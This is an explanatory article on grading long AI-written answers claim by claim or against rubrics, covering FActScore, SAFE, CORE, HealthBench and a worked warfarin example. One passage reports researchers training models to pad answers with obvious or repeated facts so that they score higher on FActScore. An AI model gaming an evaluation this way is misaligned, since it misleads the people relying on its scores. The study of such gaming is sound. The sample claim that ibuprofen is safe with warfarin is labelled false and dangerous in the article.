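# Scoring long answers by splitting them into yes-or-no claims

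## What it means to score a long answer claim by claim

In claim-by-claim scoring, an evaluator grades a long written answer by breaking the job into small yes-or-no questions, answering each one, and adding up the results. For example, the evaluator might check whether a statement about a drug dose is true, or whether an essay mentions the right statute. Schools and universities have long marked essays criterion by criterion, and AI researchers now use the method on text written by language models or by people with a model's help.

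Short answers rarely need to be scored claim by claim. To grade a reply to "What is the capital of Peru?", an evaluator compares it with an answer key. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade law exams, calls an answer open-text when no key can list every acceptable version. Two candidates may reach different results on the same case and both deserve credit if each argues a defensible position.

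Long answers also mix truth and error. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence and found that about 40% of the sentences mixed statements supported by the source with unsupported ones. A single verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" on an answer several paragraphs long leaves out most of what a careful reader would notice.

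An alternative is a whole-answer judgement, often called holistic grading, which gives the complete answer one grade or preference without separate decisions about its parts. Experts disagree a good deal when they grade this way. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.58 with those of the others. This statistic measures how strongly judgements in the same group, here the marks for one essay, resemble each other, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). The average of all 17 professors' marks had a reliability of 0.96, but few evaluators can afford to hire that many experts.

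### Why oversight research needs a number

Scalable oversight is one field that depends on such scores. It studies how people can supervise AI systems at tasks they cannot reliably do or check alone. A common experiment in the field is "sandwiching". In the version described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), non-experts work with a model on a task beyond their own skill, and experts then judge the outcome. Researchers can compare what people write with and without the AI to learn whether it helped.

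In a study at OpenAI, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors write critiques of faulty programs, sometimes starting from a critic model's draft. The assisted critiques were more comprehensive than the unassisted ones. In a similar medical trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, researchers randomised 92 physicians, some of whom could use GPT-4, and asked them open-ended questions about how to manage five patients. The researchers scored the answers against rubrics that experts had written. The GPT-4 group scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

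McAleese and colleagues point out that asking readers which answer they prefer can overstate how good a model is, because style affects preferences. And even if readers prefer assisted work to unassisted work, the person may have added nothing to what the AI would have done alone.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) could answer that question in *Human-AI Complementarity* because they had accuracy figures. People and an AI fact-checker rated 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. Using the AI's rating where it was confident, and the majority vote of several people where it was not, gave 89.3%. When those people could also see the evidence the AI had found, accuracy rose to 91.3%. Any of the last three figures would look like a success for AI help if compared only with individual people, but the best is just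 3.6 points above the AI alone. The researchers rated single sentences because good reference labels for whole responses were harder to collect. Making the same kind of comparison for whole answers requires building the accuracy figure from smaller parts.

### Two routes to a score

Those parts can come from the answer or from the question.

To score a long answer claim by claim, an evaluator splits the finished answer into claims, which are short statements that someone can check as true or false. Many papers call them atomic facts. FActScore, the method of Min and colleagues, splits biographies into claims and checks them against Wikipedia.

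On the rubric route, the evaluator writes a list of requirements, called rubric items, before reading any answer. An answer either meets an item, such as "advises against ibuprofen", or does not. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, used this route in a sandwiching experiment about planning websites. They split each intended website into atomic requirements and counted how many appeared in the planning document. With GPT-5 writing the document, the share was 0.48 when the user gave only an initial request and 0.67 when the system first led the user through a series of small choices. Another language model played most of the users, so the result is better evidence about the procedure than about how people would respond to it.

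Where the difference between claims and rubric items does not matter, "item" covers both. The person or AI model that decides whether an item is met is the grader, and the grader's yes or no on one item is a verdict. The additive score then combines the verdicts:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here n is the number of items, vᵢ is 1 if the grader passes item i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the item's weight in points. With equal weights, the score is the share of items passed. FActScore uses equal weights, and so do Zhou and colleagues.

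### The warfarin answer

Suppose a person who takes warfarin asks an AI model what to take for a headache. The model's answer makes ten claims:

1. Warfarin helps prevent blood clots.
2. Its main side effect is a higher risk of bleeding.
3. People on warfarin need regular blood tests to check their dose.
4. They should ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking any new medicine.
5. Paracetamol is safe to take with warfarin.
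6. The right dose of paracetamol is the lowest one that controls the pain.
7. More than four 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, for longer than a few days, may slow clotting.
8. Someone still in pain after three or four days of paracetamol should speak to a pharmacist or doctor.
9. A sudden bad headache with confusion or slurred speech can be a sign of bleeding in the brain.
10. Ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin.

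Nine of these are true, and the answer scores 9/10, or 0.90. The tenth could put the person in hospital.

The first nine claims follow two guidance pages from Britain's National Health Service, *Warfarin* and *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*. According to the second page, patients should not take ibuprofen or aspirin with warfarin unless a doctor has agreed, because both raise the chance of bleeding.

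A nationwide Danish study, *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2025), estimated that risk in 51,794 patients who started anticoagulants, the class of drugs that includes warfarin, after a clot in a vein. After adjustment for other patient differences, hospital-diagnosed bleeding was 1.79 times as frequent during ibuprofen use as during periods without any painkiller of its type (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 2.36). For bleeding inside the skull, the ratio was 3.22 for these painkillers as a group. The study was observational and its patients took several different anticoagulants, so the ratios may not carry over to warfarin, but the increase in bleeding is consistent with the NHS advice. This patient has more reason than most to avoid ibuprofen, because a headache can be a symptom of bleeding in the brain.

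### Precision and coverage

The 0.90 is a measure of precision: of everything the answer states, how much is right?

precision = true claims / all claims in the answer

Precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues acknowledge this about their own score, and add that a model can raise it by stating fewer facts. A two-word reply to the warfarin question, "Take paracetamol", makes one claim, which is true, so it scores 1.00.

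The rubric route mostly measures coverage, which many papers call recall: of everything a good answer needed, how much is there?

coverage = rubric items met / all rubric items

A rubric for the warfarin question might have five items: recommend paracetamol, give its dose limit, advise against ibuprofen, describe the warning signs of a bleed, and tell the patient when to seek help. "Take paracetamol" meets one of the five, so its score drops to 0.20. The ten-claim answer meets four and scores 0.80.

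Deleting the sentence about ibuprofen from the ten-claim answer raises its precision from 0.90 to 1.00, as it should. Its coverage stays at 0.80, because an answer that doesn't mention ibuprofen fails the item "advises against ibuprofen" just as one that recommends it does. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the grader mark an item as contradicted as well as missing, and by subtracting points for a contradiction. To keep plain yes-or-no verdicts, an evaluator can instead add a prohibition to the rubric, such as "does not recommend ibuprofen". An answer that doesn't mention ibuprofen passes that item, while one that recommends it fails. The rubric route therefore measures mostly coverage, but it can also check for what the answer gets wrong.

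An answer can become more comprehensive but less accurate, or the reverse. McAleese and colleagues saw this tradeoff in code critiques. They describe a choice between a critique that finds a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and one that makes no errors but raises only two minor quibbles. They found that longer critiques tended to score higher on comprehensiveness, which they liken to recall, but also contained more invented bugs.

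In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) measured precision and recall on the same answers from six fairly small or older models. In one set of 200 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the longest answers, with about eight claims for every fact in the reference list. It had the highest recall of the six models (44.4%) and the lowest precision (28.6%). GPT-4o mini made about five claims per reference fact and had nearly the same recall (42.6%) with higher precision (38.6%). Longer answers can therefore cover some additional facts, but a model that picks its facts well can get most of that coverage with fewer claims. They conclude that models generally do better on precision than on recall. All six models did so on the other two question sets, but on this one three of them had higher recall than precision.

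### What counts as true, and how graders go wrong

Every accuracy figure depends on a reference standard, the source that the evaluator treats as the truth. For the warfarin answer, it is the NHS guidance. The choice of standard can change scores substantially. Min and colleagues gave ChatGPT a score of 58% on biographies of 183 people, with human annotators checking the claims against English Wikipedia. Jafari and colleagues used the same 183 people and also relied on Wikipedia, but their AI grader checked claims only against passages retrieved by a search step. GPT-4o mini, a later model from the same company, got a precision of 13.3%. The newer model is unlikely to have been that much worse at biographies. Most of the failed claims in the later study were unsupported by the retrieved passages rather than contradicted by them, so much of the gap probably comes from which text the grader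 could check. A reference standard can also contain mistakes.

A grader can wrongly fail a claim that the answer meets or wrongly pass one that it doesn't. Sensitivity is the share of met claims that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of unmet claims that it fails. A grader that passed all ten warfarin claims would give the dangerous answer full marks. It would be right on nine of the ten claims and have perfect sensitivity, but its specificity would be zero.

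More graders help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three AI models learned from the same bad web page that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. They will agree about claim 10, but their three verdicts will carry almost no more information than one. Statisticians express this as an effective number, which is the number of independent verdicts that would carry the same information as the correlated ones. For three graders who always vote alike, it is one. Many methods for estimating accuracy assume conditional independence, which means that once the truth about an item is known, one grader's verdict gives no further clue to another's. The three misinformed models violate that assumption. The assumption matters most for latent class models, which infer both the hidden truth and the graders' error rates from the pattern of verdicts alone.

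### Where the method came from

The distinction between grading a whole answer and grading its parts comes from education. Holistic marking gives an essay one grade for its overall quality, and British researchers were testing a version with several markers per essay by 1934. Analytic marking scores each criterion separately and combines the results. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the rubrics now used for language models back to this tradition. They add a finer-grained type, the atomic rubric, in which the grader decides only whether the answer meets a criterion, not how well.

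The idea of scoring small units came from research on text summaries. In 2004 Nenkova and Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method, which was meant to make human evaluation less subjective (*QAPyramid*, 2024). Experts extract content units from human-written summaries, and annotators then decide, yes or no, whether a machine's summary contains each unit. For example, "Two men were indicted" and "Court indicted two men" express the same unit (*Artemis*, 2020). Nenkova and Passonneau noticed that the list of units kept growing as they added more human summaries, since people differ about which facts matter. The score is "recall-style" (*Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, 2019) because the units come from the reference texts.

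In 2023, FActScore kept a unit of about the same size but reversed the direction of the check, extracting facts from the machine's text and looking for them in the reference. Expert rubrics have since returned to measuring coverage, meaning whether an answer includes what it should. Nagl reports that from 2025 onwards, legal benchmarks and teaching tools converged on one design, where an expert writes a rubric for each task and a language model checks the answers against it. HealthBench, also from 2025, scores answers to health questions in a similar way.

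## Splitting an answer into claims

Evaluators now usually leave the splitting to a language model. The full procedure has seven steps, though many methods skip some of them:

1. Select the sentences that evidence could confirm or refute. "Warfarin helps prevent blood clots" stays in, while "I hope you feel better soon" goes out.
2. Split each of those sentences into claims.
3. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It is safe to take with warfarin" becomes "Ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin".
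4. Drop claims that have nothing to do with the question.
5. Remove repeats.
6. Look up evidence for each claim, in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or through a web search.
7. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

The first five steps determine which claims count, and therefore the denominator of the score. Changing these steps can change the score even if the answer and the reference standard stay the same.

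### How finely to split

Suppose the warfarin answer contains these two sentences: "Paracetamol is safe to take with warfarin at the lowest dose that controls the pain, but more than four 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, for longer than a few days, may slow clotting. Ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin."

A coarse split treats each sentence as one claim. The ten-claim list has three claims from the first sentence and one from the second. A very fine split would add "Paracetamol can control pain" and "Paracetamol comes in 500 mg tablets", which the first sentence implies but doesn't state.

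| Split | True claims in the two sentences | Score for the two sentences | Score for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| As in the ten-claim list | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Very fine | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Splitting the paracetamol advice into more claims makes the ibuprofen error count for less. But coarse splits fail true statements that share a sentence with an error. If the answer had given the paracetamol limit as twelve tablets, the coarse split would have failed the whole first sentence, including its correct advice to take the lowest dose that works.

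Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured how the splitting method affects the scores of real answers in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. They took 6,000 biographies, 500 from each of 12 language models, split each one in seven ways and checked all the claims with the same system. Across the seven methods, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%.

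Most of the spread in scores comes from one method, which built claims by parsing the grammar of each sentence. It turned the phrase "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", which a Wikipedia article is unlikely to state. The other six methods all scored between 33.0% and 35.3%, and the coarsest and finest of these both averaged 33.0%. So finer splitting doesn't raise scores in general. It produces more false claims as well as more true ones, and its effect on a particular answer depends on which sentences contain the errors.

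A bad split can also change which model scores higher. GPT-4 beat ChatGPT by 2.6 to 4.0 points under each of the other six methods, but ChatGPT led by 1.2 points under the parser.

The most fine-grained method got its detail from worked examples. Wanner and colleagues split 21 sentences by hand, following Bertrand Russell's idea that an atomic fact gives one property of a thing or one relation between things, and showed the model the most relevant of these examples. Rewording the instruction made little difference.

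### FActScore and its successors

FActScore set the pattern for most later methods. Min and colleagues computed the precision of each answer, counting a claim as true if the knowledge source supports it, and then averaged across prompts. For a language model M:

FActScore(M) = average precision of M's answers, over the prompts that M answers

Prompts that the model declines to answer drop out of the average. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of them, which probably helped its score.

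Min and colleagues chose the claim as their unit because many sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, and people can disagree about what counts as "partly supported". They explicitly assumed that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim is equally important, and that the facts in the source neither conflict nor overlap.

They tested the method on biographies checked against Wikipedia because the assumptions hold fairly well there. They still found exceptions when they examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported in answers from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web. Five were matters of opinion, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent. The assumption that all claims are equally important is harder to defend outside biographies, because it gives the ibuprofen claim the same weight as the claim that warfarin helps prevent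 clots.

Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated the procedure. One language model splits the text into claims, a search step finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and a second model uses them to label each claim true or false. The researchers reported that the automated scores came within two percentage points of the human ones.

*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt this pipeline with freely available models, using Olmo to split answers into claims and Gemma to check them. Across ten language models, its scores correlated above 0.99 with the original ones. But the scores were lower, with GPT-4's biographies at 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% in the two original configurations. An evaluator can therefore trust such a pipeline's ranking of models more than the percentages it produces.

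SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) rewrites each claim to stand alone and drops irrelevant ones, two steps that FActScore's automated version lacks. It also searches Google instead of Wikipedia, five times per claim by default. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with human verdicts on 786 claims. Three annotators with full internet access judged each claim, and the majority verdict counted as correct. FActScore matched that verdict on 70.0% of claims and SAFE on 84.5%. FActScore rejected many true claims because it used only one Wikipedia page. SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer, while FActScore took 40 seconds and cost $0.02.

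Zhao and colleagues then built a cheaper method, BAFE. It tries Wikipedia first, then rewrites only the claims that fail there and runs a single Google search for each. It agreed with the annotators on 89.3% of claims, and each answer took about seven minutes and cost about $0.07. BAFE has no relevance filter, partly because earlier research had found that SAFE's filter removed relevant claims.

Song and colleagues designed VeriScore, also from 2024, to read neighbouring sentences and extract only claims that someone could verify. This shortens the list considerably. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on 380 answers that averaged 465 words. SAFE checked 94 claims per answer and VeriScore checked 34.

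Their own method, ElementCheck, often doesn't split at all. It works as follows:

1. Select the checkable sentences and resolve their pronouns.
2. List the pairs of things that each sentence connects, such as a discoverer and a discovery, and join the pairs into a graph.
3. If the graph is in one piece and no two things in it are more than three links apart, check the sentence whole.
4. Otherwise, check each link separately, with the full sentence still in view. If any links remain unresolved and none is refuted, write new claims around the unresolved ones and search again.

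Wang and colleagues compared ElementCheck with VeriScore on 2,468 sentences that both methods had covered, using GPT-4o-mini throughout. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct verdicts across the categories so that a common category can't dominate. With three categories (supported, refuted and not enough evidence), ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%. With only yes or no, they scored about the same, at 73.8% and 74.4%. For an additive score built on yes-or-no verdicts, ElementCheck's advantage over VeriScore is mainly that it checks fewer units, about 17.5 sentences per answer.

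In a version that sent every sentence down the same path, adding the second search raised the share of unsupported sentences the system caught from 16% to 52%. Doubling the number of search results in the first round didn't help.

Some recent methods split the reference as well as the answer. Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks*, evaluate AI agents that answer questions about changing business data. A program recomputes the correct answer at the time of the test, and a language model then splits both texts and matches their claims. The share of the answer's claims that find a match is the precision, and the share of the reference's claims is the recall. They also report an overlap score:

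overlap = matched claims / (answer claims + reference claims − matched claims)

Irrelevant claims stay in the answer's list here and lower its precision. They also lowered the scores that Min and colleagues got from human annotators, because they counted in the total but never as supported. SAFE removes them. The choice matters because Min and colleagues' annotators marked roughly 10% to 16% of claims as irrelevant, depending on the model. Some of those claims followed from an earlier false one, as when a biography names the wrong film and then describes it. Removing irrelevant claims keeps one mistake from counting several times, but it also means an answer isn't penalized for padding.

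### Whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate

The usual argument for splitting is that small claims are easier to check. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested this by checking the same texts with and without splitting. When they split a text, they looked up evidence for each claim, averaged the grader's scores and turned the average into one verdict on the whole text. The texts were short claims from Wikipedia (the WiCE dataset) and ChatGPT answers to general-knowledge questions (FELM). The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for some of the combinations.

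| Text | Grader | No split | VeriScore split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

AlignScore, the weakest grader, gained a little from the finer split. MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against documents, did much better on the short Wikipedia claims when they were left whole. On the longer answers, splitting each answer into five claims with VeriScore helped both graders slightly, while splitting it into nearly nine with FActScore lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by more than seven points. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, since splitting makes each claim easier to judge but each extra claim adds another chance of a bad split or a bad search result.

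The trade-off is most severe when the evaluator passes a text only if all its claims pass. Suppose a grader correctly passes 95% of true claims and its mistakes are independent. A true sentence split into four claims then passes only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). With an additive score, one mistaken verdict in four removes only a quarter of the credit. Losses in these experiments therefore don't translate directly into errors in a score like FActScore.

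*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the grader of that name, applied the all-must-pass rule to claims that typically split into two to four parts. Splitting hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy but raised the cost two- to fourfold. The paper advises against splitting until it brings a clear gain.

Forcing every claim into the same template is worse than splitting freely. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) compared a free split with a template of six slots: who, what, when, where, why and how. Compared with direct checking, the free split lost up to 7.4 points of accuracy and the template up to 27.6. Short claims rarely contain all six pieces of information, so the template produced fragments too vague to check.

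Results on claims about numbers are mixed. In *QuanTemp* (2024), splitting improved macro F1, which weights each verdict category equally, by 31.6%. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting made performance worse because some of the sub-questions dealt with side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the main point. That system also sampled several lines of reasoning for each claim, which already covered the aspects that splitting should bring out. Splitting may help less when the grader reasons at length.

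Each part of a split claim also needs evidence that matches it. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) used real-world claims in which annotators had marked the evidence for each part separately. Splitting helped when the grader got the right evidence for each part and judged the parts reliably. With coarser evidence and noisy verdicts, splitting made no difference or made the results worse.

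If the best claim size depends on the grader, an evaluator could match the two. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, define a claim's atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and a claim with four has atomicity 2. They merged single facts into larger claims and measured different graders' confidence at each size. With retrieved evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident about single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims with four facts.

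Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide whether to split a claim further, rewarding it when the grader's confidence rose. On text from PerplexityAI, accuracy for claims with two or four facts rose by 0.12 on average (on a scale from 0 to 1). On text from ChatGPT, confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy. For ChatGPT claims with four facts and retrieved evidence, accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the fixed splitting methods. Training a splitter to raise its grader's confidence is risky unless someone also checks the verdicts against human labels.

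### How claims go wrong

Hand checks suggest that language models mostly split text into claims faithfully. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 more were accurate but unclear without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 split passages, including five where the meaning had shifted slightly.

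Errors at these rates can still matter if they fall on important claims. Hu and colleagues read cases in which splitting had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and sorted the faults into missing context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and altered meaning. FActScore's splitter more often broke text into too many pieces, while VeriScore's more often left things out. For instance, VeriScore dropped the last sentence of a passage on the Su-57 fighter jet, which described what the aircraft's success would depend on.

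Selection can therefore lose content before splitting starts. Selecting claim by claim doesn't seem to help. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), models picked out checkable statements about as accurately from whole sentences as from claims, and using sentences took much less compute.

A claim that has lost its context is usually missing a name. Zhao and colleagues give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film it refers to. Adding the name solves this, but each addition makes the claim larger and adds a detail that could be wrong. *The Warrant Gap* cites Gunjal and Durrett's proposed compromise, "molecular facts", which are claims with just enough context to be understood on their own.

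Lost qualifiers are harder to notice because the claim still reads well. The warfarin answer warns about taking more than four paracetamol tablets in 24 hours "for longer than a few days". Without that phrase, the claim would also cover a single day's use. A splitter can also turn a false statement into a true one. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that a claim can be factual and still misrepresent the sentence it came from. The answer then gets credit for something it never stated. Splitting often removes links such as "because" and "unless" too, and claims that are each true can then mislead when read together.

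Splitters sometimes invent claims. The parser that Wanner and colleagues tested produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees. Only 86% of the parser's claims had support in their source sentences, compared with 96% to 98% for most of the other methods. A grader will usually fail an invented claim, so the model that wrote the answer loses points for the splitter's mistake.

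When a splitter leaves a compound claim intact, the grader may wrongly accept the whole claim on evidence for only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this tendency in its error analysis.

### Trivial and repeated claims

A writer can also exploit the splitting step by padding an answer with obvious facts. Ten statements such as "Warfarin is a medicine" would raise the warfarin answer's score from 9/10 to 19/20, but the ibuprofen advice would be just as dangerous.

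Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to do this. Biographies from Mistral 7B, a small open model, normally scored 54.0% on FActScore. The model scored 83.0% after training to state the obvious and 78.0% after training to repeat easy facts. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% by stating the obvious. The same trick raised Mistral's SAFE score from 61.7% to 84.8%.

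Their repair, called CORE, sits between splitting and checking. It first weights each claim by how surprising it is:

weight(c) = −log P(c | obvious facts)

The obvious facts are statements true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". A claim that follows from them has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0. CORE then selects the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another. This removes repeats and usually keeps only the more specific of "was a pilot" and "was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11".

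With CORE, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, its obvious ones 36.2% and its repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's score for obvious statements fell to 0.7%. The filter also lowers scores for honest text. Mistral's ordinary answers to medical questions dropped from 83.4% to 71.3% under SAFE. CORE measures how informative a claim is, not how much it matters to the reader. "Ibuprofen is unsafe with warfarin" could follow from common medical knowledge and still be the most important sentence in an answer.

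### Longer answers are less precise

Although padding an answer with trivia raises its precision, asking a model for a longer answer tends to lower it. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths, changing only the requested word count, and scored them with BAFE. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

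Min and colleagues had already found that facts later in a biography were less accurate. They suggested that this may happen because models state the best-documented facts first, or because early mistakes lead to later ones. To test the second idea, Zhao and colleagues put an error into the opening sentence, such as a wrong birth date, and let GPT-4o continue. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Across all the text after the opening, precision was slightly higher with the planted error (91.2%) than without it (90.8%).

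They also found that a long preceding text didn't lower precision by itself. Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. They attribute this to the model using up the facts it learned best and turning to details it produces with less confidence.

Comparing a model that writes 100 words with one that writes 500 therefore partly measures length. An evaluator can ask both for the same number of words, or report coverage alongside precision so that the longer answer gets credit for its additional facts.

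### Checking the split

The simplest check compares every claim with the sentence it came from. Wanner and colleagues had a language model do this and recommend discarding any claim that the sentence doesn't support. For their own splitter, this check removed 1.2 of 43.5 claims per biography. They call the average number of surviving claims DecompScore and use it to compare splitting methods. Repeated claims also survive and raise the score, so it is an incomplete guide by itself.

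To find what the splitter left out, an evaluator can rejoin the claims from a sentence and check whether together they contain all the information in the original. Comparing claims one at a time can't reveal these omissions. In the paracetamol example, the rejoined text would lack "for longer than a few days". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* scores each claim on whether it is verifiable, faithful and clear, and scores the full set from a sentence on whether it covers the sentence without repetition.

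A failed check can also trigger a new attempt at the split. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a layer that evaluates and repairs the output of any splitter without a reference split to compare it with. Hu and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which a language model looked for their four types of error and then revised the claims. On the ChatGPT answers in FELM, this raised accuracy with FActScore's splitter from 57.9% to 67.0%, recovering all the accuracy lost by splitting. Accuracy with VeriScore's splitter, whose output needed less repair, rose by one point. On a set of political claims, accuracy rose by about half a point with each splitter.

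An evaluator can measure how much bad splits affect the final score by correcting a sample by hand and scoring it again. *VetScore* did this for the faulty splits it had found. Scores for the corrected passages changed by 0.07 on average, but most of the 120 passages needed no correction, so the average change across the sample was only 0.006.

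## Writing rubric items before reading the answer

A rubric writer has to predict what a good answer would contain and then word each requirement so that a grader can apply it.

### From a question to a list of items

Writers of rubrics mostly follow the same steps:

1. List what a good answer must contain.
2. List what it must avoid.
3. Turn each entry into an item that tests one thing and has a yes-or-no verdict.
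4. Remove items that overlap.
5. Ask a second expert to review the list, and try it on some sample answers.

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had lawyers and finance professionals write rubrics under five rules. Each item had to be correct, test exactly one thing, contain all the information needed to judge it, and be objective enough that most readers would reach the same verdict. Together, the items had to cover everything in a perfect answer without repeating anything.

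The rule that each item should test one thing makes partial credit possible. Suppose the warfarin rubric had a single item, "recommends paracetamol, gives its limit and advises against ibuprofen". The ten-claim answer does the first two and gets the third dangerously wrong, so neither yes nor no would describe it accurately. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, add that a grader who judges several qualities together tends to let the judgement of one affect the others, and that separate verdicts show which items graders apply unreliably. However, according to Nagl, studies that split criteria more and more finely did not always find an improvement.

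The rule that an item must contain all the information needed to grade it is easy to break. For example, a grader can't apply "Gives the dose limit for paracetamol" without knowing the limit.

A rubric for the warfarin question could look like this, with the facts again taken from the NHS guidance:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| 1. Recommends paracetamol for the pain | +1 |
| 2. Warns against more than four 500 mg paracetamol tablets in 24 hours for longer than a few days | +1 |
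| 3. Advises against ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed to it | +1 |
| 4. Names a sign that the headache could be bleeding in the brain, such as confusion or slurred speech | +1 |
| 5. Tells the patient to speak to a pharmacist or doctor if the pain lasts more than three or four days | +1 |
| 6. States or implies that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin | −1 |

Item 6 is a penalty item, so an answer that meets it has done something wrong and loses points. The maximum is the sum of the positive points, which is five here. The ten-claim answer meets items 1, 2, 4 and 5 but also item 6, so it scores 3/5, or 0.60. Without its sentence about ibuprofen, the same answer scores 0.80.

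Rewording item 6 as a prohibition worth one point would keep these two answers in the same order (4/6 and 5/6), but a blank page would also earn that point. With a penalty item, a blank page earns nothing.

### Medical rubrics

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. The rubrics have 48,562 items in total, and the project involved 262 physicians. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested their own medical assistant on HealthBench and describe its scoring in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. Each item carries between −10 and +10 points. The maximum score is the sum of the positive points, and a total below zero counts as zero.

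One of their examples shows how hard it is to avoid overlap between items. A clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for recommending a specific dose of clotting factor. It also takes away 10 points for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The assistant's answer mentioned fluids but never told the clinician to call for help, and it gave no dose. Its total was −3, so its score was 0. Without the penalty item, it would have scored 7/25, or 0.28.

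The two items about calling for help differ slightly. An answer that gave the instruction in its last line would fail the first item without triggering the penalty. But an answer that never gives the instruction is marked down twice for one omission. The writers may have intended this for an emergency, although a single item with more points would have made that clearer.

Most HealthBench rubric items apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. OpenAI collected the 3,671 conversations that use them into a subset meant to reflect agreement among physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) note in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the 34 criteria have only 30 different wordings. Physicians still disagree on 22.5% of the verdicts about them.

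In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of 2,500 Chinese clinical cases from 36 specialties 30 yes-or-no items. They chose 30 after a pilot in which rubrics with too few items missed core content, those with too many included minor details, and most cases needed between 28 and 32. Some items are specific to a case, such as a drug dose, while others recur across cases, such as those on safety and communication.

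A team of 141 physicians built the cases, and a physician other than the case's author reviewed each one. Senior clinicians later audited about a fifth of the cases that passed a difficulty filter. All 30 items count equally, and unsafe advice carries no explicit penalty. The researchers acknowledge that the score therefore doesn't capture how serious an error is.

Zheng and colleagues also had physicians write answers to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded them against the rubrics. The answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 items. Most of the physicians were residents, who are still in specialist training, but the low average suggests that the rubrics describe a more exhaustive answer than doctors normally write, so an answer that meets a third of the items may be ordinary.

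### Professional and research rubrics

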